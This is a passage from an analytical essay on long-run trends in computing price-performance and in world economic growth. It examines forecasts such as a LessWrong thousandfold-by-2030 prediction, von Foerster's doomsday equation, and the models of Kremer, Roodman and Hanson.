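| 2006–2015 | GPUs, 32-bit (Coyle and Hampton) | 39% | 2.1 years |
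| 2015–2022 | GPUs, 32-bit (Coyle and Hampton) | 21% | 3.7 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years |

The CPU slowdown occurred because shrinking transistors stopped reducing their power use proportionally. Until about 2004, manufacturers could put twice as many smaller transistors on a chip without the chip producing more heat. Clock speeds then stalled, and manufacturers added more processor cores to each chip instead. Extra cores help a computer do many tasks at once, but they do little to speed up a single task that it cannot split up.

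The 21-year doubling time for recent CPUs is an average across four benchmarks with differing results. One of them, which times single tasks in decimal arithmetic, shows the cost of computing rising by about 15% a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up prices, and that pandemic chip shortages may have added to this. Without that benchmark, the average doubling time is about eight years, which is still very slow by historical standards.

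The start of the slowdown is less clear. The working paper puts it in the mid-2010s, while the published article, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), puts it in 2010. Yet in the working paper's CPU estimates, the largest drop in the growth rate comes at 2005. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the dates when the growth rate could change, so their method cannot date the slowdown precisely.

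Some observers noticed the slowdown as it happened. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, found that the price of computing had been falling tenfold about every four years, but that a tenfold fall now took about twelve. Grace warned that the data were messy and that errors could outweigh a few years of progress. The finding has held up well for the hardware it covered. Coyle and Hampton's GPU rate for 2015–2022 also implies a tenfold gain every twelve years.

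The GPU slowdown after 2015 differs from the fast progress of NVIDIA's datacenter chips mostly because the studies count different things. Coyle and Hampton measured the 32-bit performance of general-purpose circuits across a broad range of GPUs, while NVIDIA put much of its effort in those years into tensor cores. How much the whole computing sector slowed depends on how much of its work had moved to GPUs. When Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs, the doubling time for 2015–2022 ranged from about 4 to 16 years, depending on what they assumed for that share.

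The latest figures come from Epoch AI, which divided the total performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the total spent on them, in constant dollars. To compare different number formats, it multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each format. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That interval includes the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic over 18 years, so the higher estimate is not good evidence that growth has sped up.

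Three years is also too short to establish a trend, because the gains arrive with each new generation of chips. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as customers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The second half of the record alone would suggest that the pace of the 1990s had returned.

### A forecast of a thousandfold gain by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the acceleration would continue. Its author added a new gaming GPU, the AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart and fitted a double exponential by eye. The curve had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, and the author projected a roughly thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential. The author argued that studies finding doubling times of two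 or three years had covered only one paradigm, the GPU, and that a new paradigm could return progress to the long-run curve.

The thousandfold figure is too high even for the post's own curve. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a 184-fold gain. Kurzweil's 2001 formula, which starts with almost the same doubling time but keeps shortening it, gives about a 260-fold gain. The author admitted that the number was rough but expected at least a hundredfold gain.

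Hardware had probably also fallen below the curve by 2023. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for that year, and the RX 7600 delivered 8 × 10^13, less than a hundredth of that. The gap is about seven doublings, though it is easy to overlook on a chart that runs from 10^−5 to 10^16.

The table compares the possible paths with Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, still gives 49% a year as the current trend, although the underlying sales data end in 2025. The observed row therefore uses measured averages for 2025 and extends that 49% trend afterward.

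| Path from 2023 | Gain by 2025 | Gain by 2026 | Gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold by 2030 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Doubling every 0.93 years | 4.4 | 9.4 | 184 |
| Thousandfold by 2030 | 7.2 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Observed, then extended at 49% a year | 2.3 | 3.5 | 17 |

So far, computing per dollar has stayed close to the ordinary exponential. To reach a thousandfold increase by 2030, it would have to double every seven months from 2025 on.

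Individual chips mostly show the same pattern. The post listed an H100 at 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second per $1,000, counting sparsity. The best chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which run to 2025, reaches 100 trillion at its launch price, only about 50% more. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 offers 2.8 times as much computing per dollar as the H100 did in late 2023. Part of that gain may come from 4-bit arithmetic, which is unusually fast on this generation of chips.

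Google's TPU v6e does reach the thousandfold path, with about seven times the performance per dollar of an H100 in 2023. But this compares Google's production cost with NVIDIA's selling price. The choice of operations can distort a comparison even more. The post listed the RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, at 83 trillion operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that its tensor cores can do 1,321 trillion at 8 bits with sparsity. The same card at the same price can therefore appear at two points on the chart, four doublings apart.

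Several commenters objected that transistors cannot shrink much further. The author replied that computing per dollar also depends on price, which could fall quickly even if chips improved slowly. Prices did have some room to fall. In the financial year that ended in January 2024, NVIDIA had revenue of $61 billion and production costs of $17 billion, so selling at cost would have raised computing per dollar about 3.6-fold. Such a cut could happen only once and would leave nothing for research. Prices have mostly risen instead. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016.

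One commenter, an AI researcher and former chip designer, thought progress was slower than exponential. Using Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing available in each year, they found that computing per dollar took six years to grow a hundredfold from 1997, then nine years to do so again, then eleven. These intervals correspond to doubling times of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years.

Other data support the direction of the change better than the exact numbers. At Nordhaus's rate for 1995–2006, a hundredfold gain would take seven and a half years. At Coyle and Hampton's GPU rate for 2006–2015, it would take 14 years, compared with the commenter's nine. For the latest period, Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 and the GB300 shows a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take between 11 and 12 years, and the 49% trend gives almost the same answer. The commenter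 was right that growth had slowed since the 1990s, but on AI chips the slowdown seems to have stopped.

### Computing per dollar and computing bought

The computing used for AI has grown much faster than computing per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every five months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, measured in doublings.

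Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold has also come more from higher spending than from better performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold in a quarter rose 40-fold. Spending has continued to climb since then. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

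Most of the growth in training computation therefore comes from larger budgets, although a chart of it can look like a dramatic acceleration of technology. If developers stopped increasing their spending and nothing else changed, training computation would grow by about 50% a year instead of 400%.

In Kurzweil's model, computing per dollar accelerates because investment grows. The boom in AI spending is a fairly good test of this, and so far it has not clearly made performance per dollar grow faster. The effect could still come later, since a new chip takes years to design and AI has only recently begun to do much of engineers' work.

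## Has the world economy grown faster as it became larger?

On average, the world economy grew faster as it became larger from the time of the first farmers until about 1970. Since then it has more than quadrupled in size, but it has grown more slowly than it did in the 1950s and 1960s. The evidence is a series of estimates of gross world product (GWP) that begins in 10,000 BCE, long before anyone kept accounts. How reliable the pattern is depends on where those early figures come from.

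### How to put a figure on output in 10,000 BCE

Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion a year, in 1990 prices. That is 4 million people times $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a bare subsistence income. People who produced much less would have starved, and any large surplus would have fed more children until income per person fell back.

The 4 million comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), the source of the population figures up to 1400. Historians estimate past populations from ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and from how many people a given area could feed with a given kind of farming. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their earliest figures were hypothetical, but said that most had some basis.

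The series uses Maddison's figures from 1500 onward. Maddison also estimated income per person for the years 1 and 1000. To fill the gaps between those dates, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. This is probably wrong for the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague, but the series shows world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

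The economist Brad De Long published the first million-year GWP series in 1998, using a different method. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and he used this relationship to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a period when people were escaping subsistence, so it may not hold for the millennia when they remained at subsistence. The method's results also matched Maddison's later estimates poorly. It puts income per person at $404 at the start of the first millennium CE and $494 at the end, while Maddison estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

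De Long also quadrupled the growth between 1800 and 2000 to account for new and better goods that price indexes miss. The adjustment makes the modern acceleration look sharper. Roodman left it out because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure.

In Roodman's series, population grew 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while income per person grew only 1.8-fold. Population growth therefore accounts for about 90% of the doublings in output over that period. From 1820 to 2019, population grew sevenfold and income per person almost 14-fold.

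Published population histories rarely differ by more than 30%, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures, a process that mistakes can survive. One much-used paper puts the number of humans between 1 million and 500,000 BCE at half a million, but multiplying its own figures for land area and population density gives 9.65 million. When Roodman asked the author, Kenneth Weiss, about this, Weiss readily assumed that the paper was wrong.

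Roodman relied on a climate-modeling database for the margins of error, which are 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the newest.

The growth rates below follow from his figures.

| Period | GWP growth per year | Doubling time of GWP | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years | 0.004% |
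| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years | 0.05% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years | 0.10% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 220 years | 0.27% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 82 years | 0.41% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years | 0.79% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years | 0.93% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years | 1.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 years | 1.5% |

The growth rate rose about a thousandfold between the first row and the peak, far more than errors in the early figures could explain. Even if true output in 10,000 BCE was half or double the estimate, growth over the following millennia was still a small fraction of 1% a year.

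The growth rate did not rise steadily, though. From 1000 to 200 BCE, GWP grew by about 0.14% a year, a pace it did not reach again until after 1000 CE. Growth also dipped between 1913 and 1950, a period with two world wars and a depression, and it has been lower since 1973 than in the quarter century before.

### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

For their 1960 paper, von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. To these they fitted the equation

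N = C/(t* − t)

Here N is world population, t is the current date, t* is the singularity date and C is a constant. Their fit raised the denominator to the power 0.99, which is close enough to 1 to ignore here. This is the growth law g = s·y^B with B = 1, so the growth rate is proportional to population. It also equals 1 divided by the number of years left until t*, and each doubling takes half of the remaining time. With 67 years left in 1960, the equation gave growth of 1.5% a year and a doubling in about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time should have shrunk to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

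The fitted value of t* was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), said the three chose the 13th because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The equation predicted population well for about three decades, though its figures were somewhat low. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were 4.1 billion, and 5.1 billion for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. Umpleby's list of *Papers on World Population* includes his 1987 check in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

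According to the population figures in Roodman's series, the equation's prediction overtook the actual population in 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern also gave Gibbs 1993 as the year, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the actual population still above the prediction in 1994. The gap then grew quickly. The equation gives 7.0 billion people for 2000 and 25 billion for 2019, when the real totals were 6.1 and 7.6 billion. A little over 8 billion people were alive on November 13, 2026.

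The equation's close fit from 1960 to 1990 is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The equation predicts that population growth will keep accelerating, but the growth rate peaked in 1968. By 1990 the predicted rate was 2.7% a year and the actual rate was 1.6%. Total population stayed close to the curve because it was about 8% above it in 1960, and because a change in the growth rate takes decades to show up in the total. Checking the growth rate would have shown that the equation was failing about twenty years earlier.

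Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but not quite fair to its inventors, who ended by discussing how society might cut the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls from talking to von Foerster that he wanted to show that a fixed formula is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to urge people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* also reported the calculation as conditional on no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food.

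### Kremer's explanation: more people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group had only sketched a reason why growth would depend on population size. The economist Michael Kremer worked out the best-known explanation in 1993, combining an old observation about food with a newer one about ideas.

Better techniques let the same land feed more people. Suppose that land is fixed and that 1% more people produce only two-thirds of 1% more food. If a new technique raises output by 1%, population can then grow by 3% before income per person falls back to subsistence. In general, if output is proportional to population raised to the power α, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

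The newer observation is about where techniques come from. Only one farmer can work a field at a time, but everyone can use the same idea. The economist Simon Kuznets had pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit all. If each person has the same small chance of finding something useful, technology grows at a rate c·P, where P is population and c is a constant. Putting the two together gives

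growth rate of population = [c/(1 − α)]·P

This is the growth law with a B of 1, the same as von Foerster's equation. The result depends on exactly how the feedback works. In an earlier model by Ronald Lee, which Kremer adapted, the growth rate depended on the logarithms of population and technology. Lee's model produces double-exponential growth, so it has no singularity date.

Kremer then tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. For each pair of neighboring estimates, he computed the average growth rate between them and estimated how that rate depended on the population at the start of the interval. Roodman reports that the regression on data up to 1960 gave an exponent B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, which means that doubling the population multiplies the growth rate by about 2.3. Another version of the regression gave 1.03.

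These estimates support Kremer's mechanism, but less strongly than the small standard errors suggest. Some of the early population figures rest on assumptions about how many people each kind of farming could feed, so a link between technology and population is partly built into the data. Trade, the size of cities and many other things also grew over the same millennia as the number of potential inventors, and a single series for the whole world cannot separate their effects.

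Regions that had no contact with one another would make a better test, because each would be a separate experiment. Roodman considered this but dropped the idea because Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that its series looks much like the world series, and McEvedy and Jones give figures for the Americas for only seven dates up to 1500.

The choice to stop at 1960 also matters because Kremer's mechanism requires people to have at least as many children when they become richer. Since the 1960s they have had fewer, and population growth has slowed while the number of potential inventors has kept rising.

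### Roodman's model

Roodman switched from population to output, which he considers the better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. He started in 10,000 BCE because older figures are even more conjectural, and because he suspects that the development of language, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how innovations spread. Before language, an innovation such as a better hand axe may have spread no faster than its maker's descendants.

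He also wanted to treat chance more carefully. Kremer's regression adds a separate random error to each gap between two estimates. Real shocks carry forward. If a plague delays an invention, output is lower afterward, and because growth depends on output, growth is slower too. Roodman's equation lets such shocks arrive continuously:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a tiny time interval, dt. The first bracket adds a constant rate, δ, to the familiar growth law. The s term is growth from reinvesting output, and δ, which comes out slightly negative, is the rate at which productive capacity wears out. The last term adds randomness through dW, a tiny random step that is as likely to go down as up, and σ sets the size of the step.

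The square root makes the variance of the random part of growth rise in proportion to the reinvestment part. The variable X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows and hits zero when output becomes infinite, then follows a random process that economists use to model interest rates. Mathematicians have known the probabilities for this process since the 1950s, so Roodman can take GWP at one date and calculate the probability of every possible value at any later date. This helps because the data are unevenly spaced, with the first two points 5,000 years apart and the last two nine years apart. However, he chose this form of randomness for mathematical convenience, and he concedes that it may misstate how random history has been.

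Roodman tested his method by simulating thousands of histories with a known B of 0.55 and estimating B from each. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with a regression like Kremer's.

### What the estimates imply

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series. They differ in when they start and in whether they use every year after 1950 or only every tenth.

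| Data | B | Median singularity date | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |

He mildly prefers the last version, whose date has a 95% range of 16 years either way. Booms and slumps in yearly data tend to reverse themselves, and because the model has no such cycles, they can make the long-run feedback look weaker than it is. In all four versions, a statistical test decisively rejects plain exponential growth. As with computing, growth could still have jumped a few times from one constant rate to another, which is how the economist Robin Hanson reads the record.

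A B of 0.55 is about half of Kremer's estimate. Roodman got nearly the same value, 0.56, when he applied his method to population.

Errors in the ancient figures matter little. Roodman scaled all the figures down in proportion to their uncertainty, which cut the oldest by almost two-thirds and hardly changed the newest. The median date moved only from 2047 to 2050. Scaling the figures up moved it to 2043.

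Recent data affect the projected date much more. To compare his series with De Long's, Roodman also ran the model on data that stopped in 2000. The median date for a singularity was then 2031 with his own series and 2022, which has already passed, with De Long's. Adding the data from 2001 to 2019 made the date from Roodman's series sixteen years later. The date is not much use for forecasting if it recedes almost as fast as time passes.

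The date keeps moving because the economy is not accelerating as the formula predicts. At the GWP of 2019, the fitted values of s and B imply growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth averaged 3.6% in the 2010s. A straight line through the data on log-log axes reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of 11% a year from 2019.

In the simulated histories, the date when output becomes infinite depends heavily on chance. Of twenty histories that begin in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, and others have not reached it by 5000 CE. The median date is 1527 CE. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain, but starting from 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is only about 1 in 10^69.

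The model fits the very long run poorly. When it starts in 1 million BCE, 98% of simulated histories never take off. Perhaps our ancestors were lucky, and only the descendants of lucky ancestors exist to study the question. Roodman also suggests that the model leaves too much out, which seems more likely. It has a single variable, so it cannot represent how population and income held each other in check before modern times, and it applies the same constants before and after people could talk.

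The model does no better with income per person. When it is fitted to that series, income becomes infinite before 6600 BCE in the median simulation. The evidence for steady feedback from size to growth therefore concerns total output and population rather than living standards, which hardly rose for most of the period and then rose very suddenly.

### Predicting each date from earlier data

The actual GWP series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is roughly what we should expect, because Roodman had fitted the model to the same series. For a harder test, he fitted the model only to figures up to 1700, simulated many paths forward to 1820, and checked where the actual GWP of 1820 fell among them. He repeated this for fourteen dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data.

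The fourteen results come in runs of high and low percentiles. If the model were right, they would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles, in no particular order. Output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile, so the model underpredicted growth in the nineteenth century. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though each new fit included the fast growth of the previous period. The four results from 1990 on are all low because the model has overpredicted growth since then.

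One result at the 95th percentile would not be remarkable. The abstract of an earlier draft by Roodman gives the nineteenth-century surge a p-value of about 0.1, which most researchers would not consider significant. Three high results in a row, followed later by four low ones, are harder to explain by chance. In a separate test of the whole series, Roodman found that errors at neighboring dates are correlated (p = 0.007).

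The timing of the errors is also awkward for the theory. The industrial revolution barely shows on the doubly logarithmic plot, but it looks like a break in this test. Someone in 1700 who knew the whole history of output and had Roodman's model would have expected growth to speed up, but would have underestimated by how much. Someone in 1990 with the same model and the history up to then would have expected faster growth than occurred.

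### A good fit that predicts an impossibility

Roodman calls this model the best statistical description of world economic history he has seen, but jokes that this is worth little by itself. The model fits 12,000 years of history fairly well and then predicts infinite output within decades, so it is unclear how we should interpret it.

He first argues that the infinity does not come from careless curve-fitting. Economists usually describe output as the product of labor, capital, skills and technology. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, people reinvest some output in capital and skills, but technology and the labor force grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Output growth then settles to a constant rate because the economist has assumed that those rates are constant.

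In Roodman's model, people can reinvest output in labor, capital, skills and technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles every input. Doubling labor, capital and skills together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy adds four units of each input in the next generation instead of one, so each input triples from two to six. Output therefore rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, each input rises sevenfold and output rises 49-fold.

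In such a model, the economy almost always shrinks toward zero or explodes instead of growing steadily. It can explode even if each new idea is harder to find than the last, because the resources for finding ideas also grow. Roodman argues that constant growth is therefore harder to explain. US income per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, even though US population growth, which might have kept it steady, fell from 2.9% to 0.7%.

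A formula can work well in one range and fail outside it, and Roodman lists several things that his model ignores. New techniques take time to spread, so growth must come in finite steps. People change their behavior when circumstances change. The economy also needs energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that renews itself slowly and shrinks as output rises, the simulated economy took off as before, used up the resources and collapsed. A model can therefore reproduce the long acceleration without predicting an infinity, so the infinity is not a good reason to reject every model of this type.

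Johansen and Sornette (2001) took a similar view in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They fitted hyperbolic curves to population and world output, and both curves reached infinity at about 2052. They interpreted this date as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, as when water freezes. They suspected that the change had already begun, because population growth had peaked around 1970.

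Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He thinks output could surge again, most plausibly because of AI, or crash. He also thinks the usual forecast, in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, is too confident.

The argument shows well that steady growth is not guaranteed, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a surge. Over the last seventy years, the most reliable part of the record, growth slowed as the economy got bigger. The case for renewed acceleration depends either on giving more weight to the long, poorly measured past than to the well-measured recent past, or on a specific reason to think that the feedback from output to ideas will strengthen.

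### Newer fits to the population record

*The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeated von Foerster's exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Plotting 1/N, the inverse of the population, is a convenient check for hyperbolic growth. If N = C/(t* − t), then 1/N falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity date, t*.

Yakovenko found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000. It points to 2030, close to von Foerster's date. Before 1700, population grew exponentially at first, by about 0.03% a year, and then gradually faster. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide was proportional to population from 1700 to 2000.

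If this is right, von Foerster's curve describes three centuries rather than twenty, and it fitted the older data fairly well because the early estimates are few and rough. A single value of B would also not fit all of history, since B would be close to zero for the early farmers and close to 1 after 1700.

In this century, 1/N has been flattening out instead of continuing in a straight line to zero. Yakovenko fits it with a curve that reaches a low point and then rises, which would put the population peak in 2030. That is far earlier than the conventional view that Roodman cites, in which population growth slows or halts by 2100. The early date probably depends heavily on the choice of curve. Because the curve is symmetrical, its low point has to fall on the date when the earlier straight line would have reached zero, and the trend from 1700 to 2000 largely determines that date.

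More flexible equations can fit the whole record, because exponential growth, S-curves and von Foerster's hyperbola can all be special cases of one general formula. But this flexibility does little to help predict the future, since curves that agree up to the present can still level off or decline afterward. Population data before 1960 did not indicate which way the curve would turn, and it eventually turned because parents wanted smaller families.

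## Was economic acceleration continuous, or a few separate jumps?

Economic growth was far faster in the twentieth century than in the time of the first farmers, but the data for the millennia in between are too poor to show whether the growth rate rose gradually or in jumps. The best-known model of jumps comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the past two million years as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate, and extends the series into the future.

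### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson took De Long's GWP series and replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE with two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. His simplest model adds up terms that each grow exponentially:

output = 2^((t − t₁)/D₁) + 2^((t − t₂)/D₂) + …

Each term is one mode. D₁ and D₂ are the modes' doubling times, t is the current date, and the dates t₁ and t₂ set how large each mode is at the start.

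The growth rate of such a sum can seem to jump even though each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector doubles every 1,000 years and a new one, a millionth of its size, doubles every 50. The growth rate of the whole economy is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's size. For about 700 years the new sector makes up less than 1% of output and adds little to total growth. About 350 years later it is as large as the old sector, and the whole economy soon grows at nearly the new sector's rate.

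A plain sum leaves no freedom in how abruptly one mode takes over from another. Hanson therefore also tried a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a measures how easily one replaces the other. If a is 1, total output is the sum of x and y. If a is large, total output is close to the larger of the two, so the switch is sharp. If a is between 0 and 1, the modes complement each other and the transition is gradual. In Hanson's best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He finds this plausible because farmers competed with hunters for land, while better farming freed workers for industry.

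| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Becomes the largest, sum | Doubling time, CES | Becomes the largest, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode doesn't match any recognizable kind of economy. Hanson thinks it is necessary in the sum only to stretch out the industrial revolution, which the CES formula does without an extra mode.

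The average error is 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version. Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the growth modes somewhat, because both versions have eight adjustable numbers while a hyperbola has three. A close fit to De Long's series also doesn't guarantee a close fit to history, since by Roodman's margins of error the population figure for the year 1 could be off by 75%.

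The hunting mode has especially little support. It depends on the two early estimates and a figure of about 4 million people for 10,000 BCE. One of the early estimates, Kenneth Weiss's half a million, is doubtful because his own figures imply 9.65 million. Replacing it with 9.65 million would mean that population fell over the next 700,000 years. Dropping it would leave only two points, which almost any growth law can fit.

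Growth since 2000 allows a small test. In the CES version, which Hanson prefers, the economy is still only halfway into the industrial mode, and growth should keep rising toward 12% a year. This version implies that output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, while the sum implies about 2.4-fold. According to Roodman, output doubled. Hanson's data probably include De Long's allowance for new and better goods, and adding that allowance at its historical pace raises actual growth to about 2.3-fold. The sum therefore did reasonably well, and the CES version did worse.

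He got a similar result when he fitted both versions to data that stopped in 1900. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

### A next mode with a doubling time of weeks

To estimate how fast another mode might grow, Hanson treated the past speedups as samples. He started from the growth of animal brains, which he regards as having made a human economy possible. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over 550 million years. In the CES version, the hunting economy then grew about 150 times as fast as brains had, farming about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by each factor gives possible doubling times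 of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the new mode.

The start date of the next growth mode is far less certain. If a mode ends once it has multiplied output by about as much as an earlier mode did, the next transition would fall in 1976 or 1996 based on the hunting and farming modes, or in 2072 based on the growth of brains. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson also worked out what a transition would look like if it began in 2041 and led to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. In the first year, the growth rate would rise by only 6%, say from 3% to 3.2%. By 2047, output would have grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

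The forecast has changed a good deal between versions. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) forecast a doubling time of between one month and four years. The calculation in the 2000 draft still gives a range of about three weeks to four years, because the unnamed mode adds two small speedups to the sample. The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on choosing the CES version and on an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. If we use 15 years instead, the same calculation gives three weeks to three months.

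Three samples would be too few even if these inputs were exact. If all the speedups come from one fixed distribution, the next one has an even chance of falling outside the range of the previous three, possibly by a wide margin. Leaving out animal brains, which are not an economy, raises that chance to two in three because only two samples remain. The method also assumes that there will be a next mode.

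Hanson became more cautious as he revised the paper. In the May 2000 draft, he concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the later version, as quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, he wrote that it "could see" one. In the later version's abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time of days.

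Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible. Hanson's more believable explanation is that a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. Roodman notes that if such revolutions kept coming, each much faster than the last, output would still become infinite in a finite time.

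Over long periods, the jumps and the hyperbola are hard to tell apart. In Hanson's figures, each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, and each transition multiplied the growth rate by somewhat over a hundred. A smooth growth law with a B of about 0.9 would produce the same overall rise. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that growth rates in De Long's data rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. The two models differ in the periods between transitions. If acceleration was continuous, growth should have sped up during the farming era.

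### Did growth speed up before industry?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examined the claim that the economic growth rate rose in proportion to output from the first farmers until the twentieth century. He found very little evidence of such a speedup and concluded that a single transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

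Garfinkel's main complaint is about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book. He nevertheless fitted the growth law to Kremer's data, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. B was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

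The result changes if longer intervals are given more weight. B is then significantly positive for most of the record, but mainly because growth was slow between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, B again stays close enough to zero to be consistent with exponential growth until about the industrial revolution.

Fitting the whole record, as Kremer did, cannot show whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few jumps. Garfinkel points out that if population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, the same regression would find a positive B. A positive B shows only that growth is faster now than it used to be, which both accounts accept.

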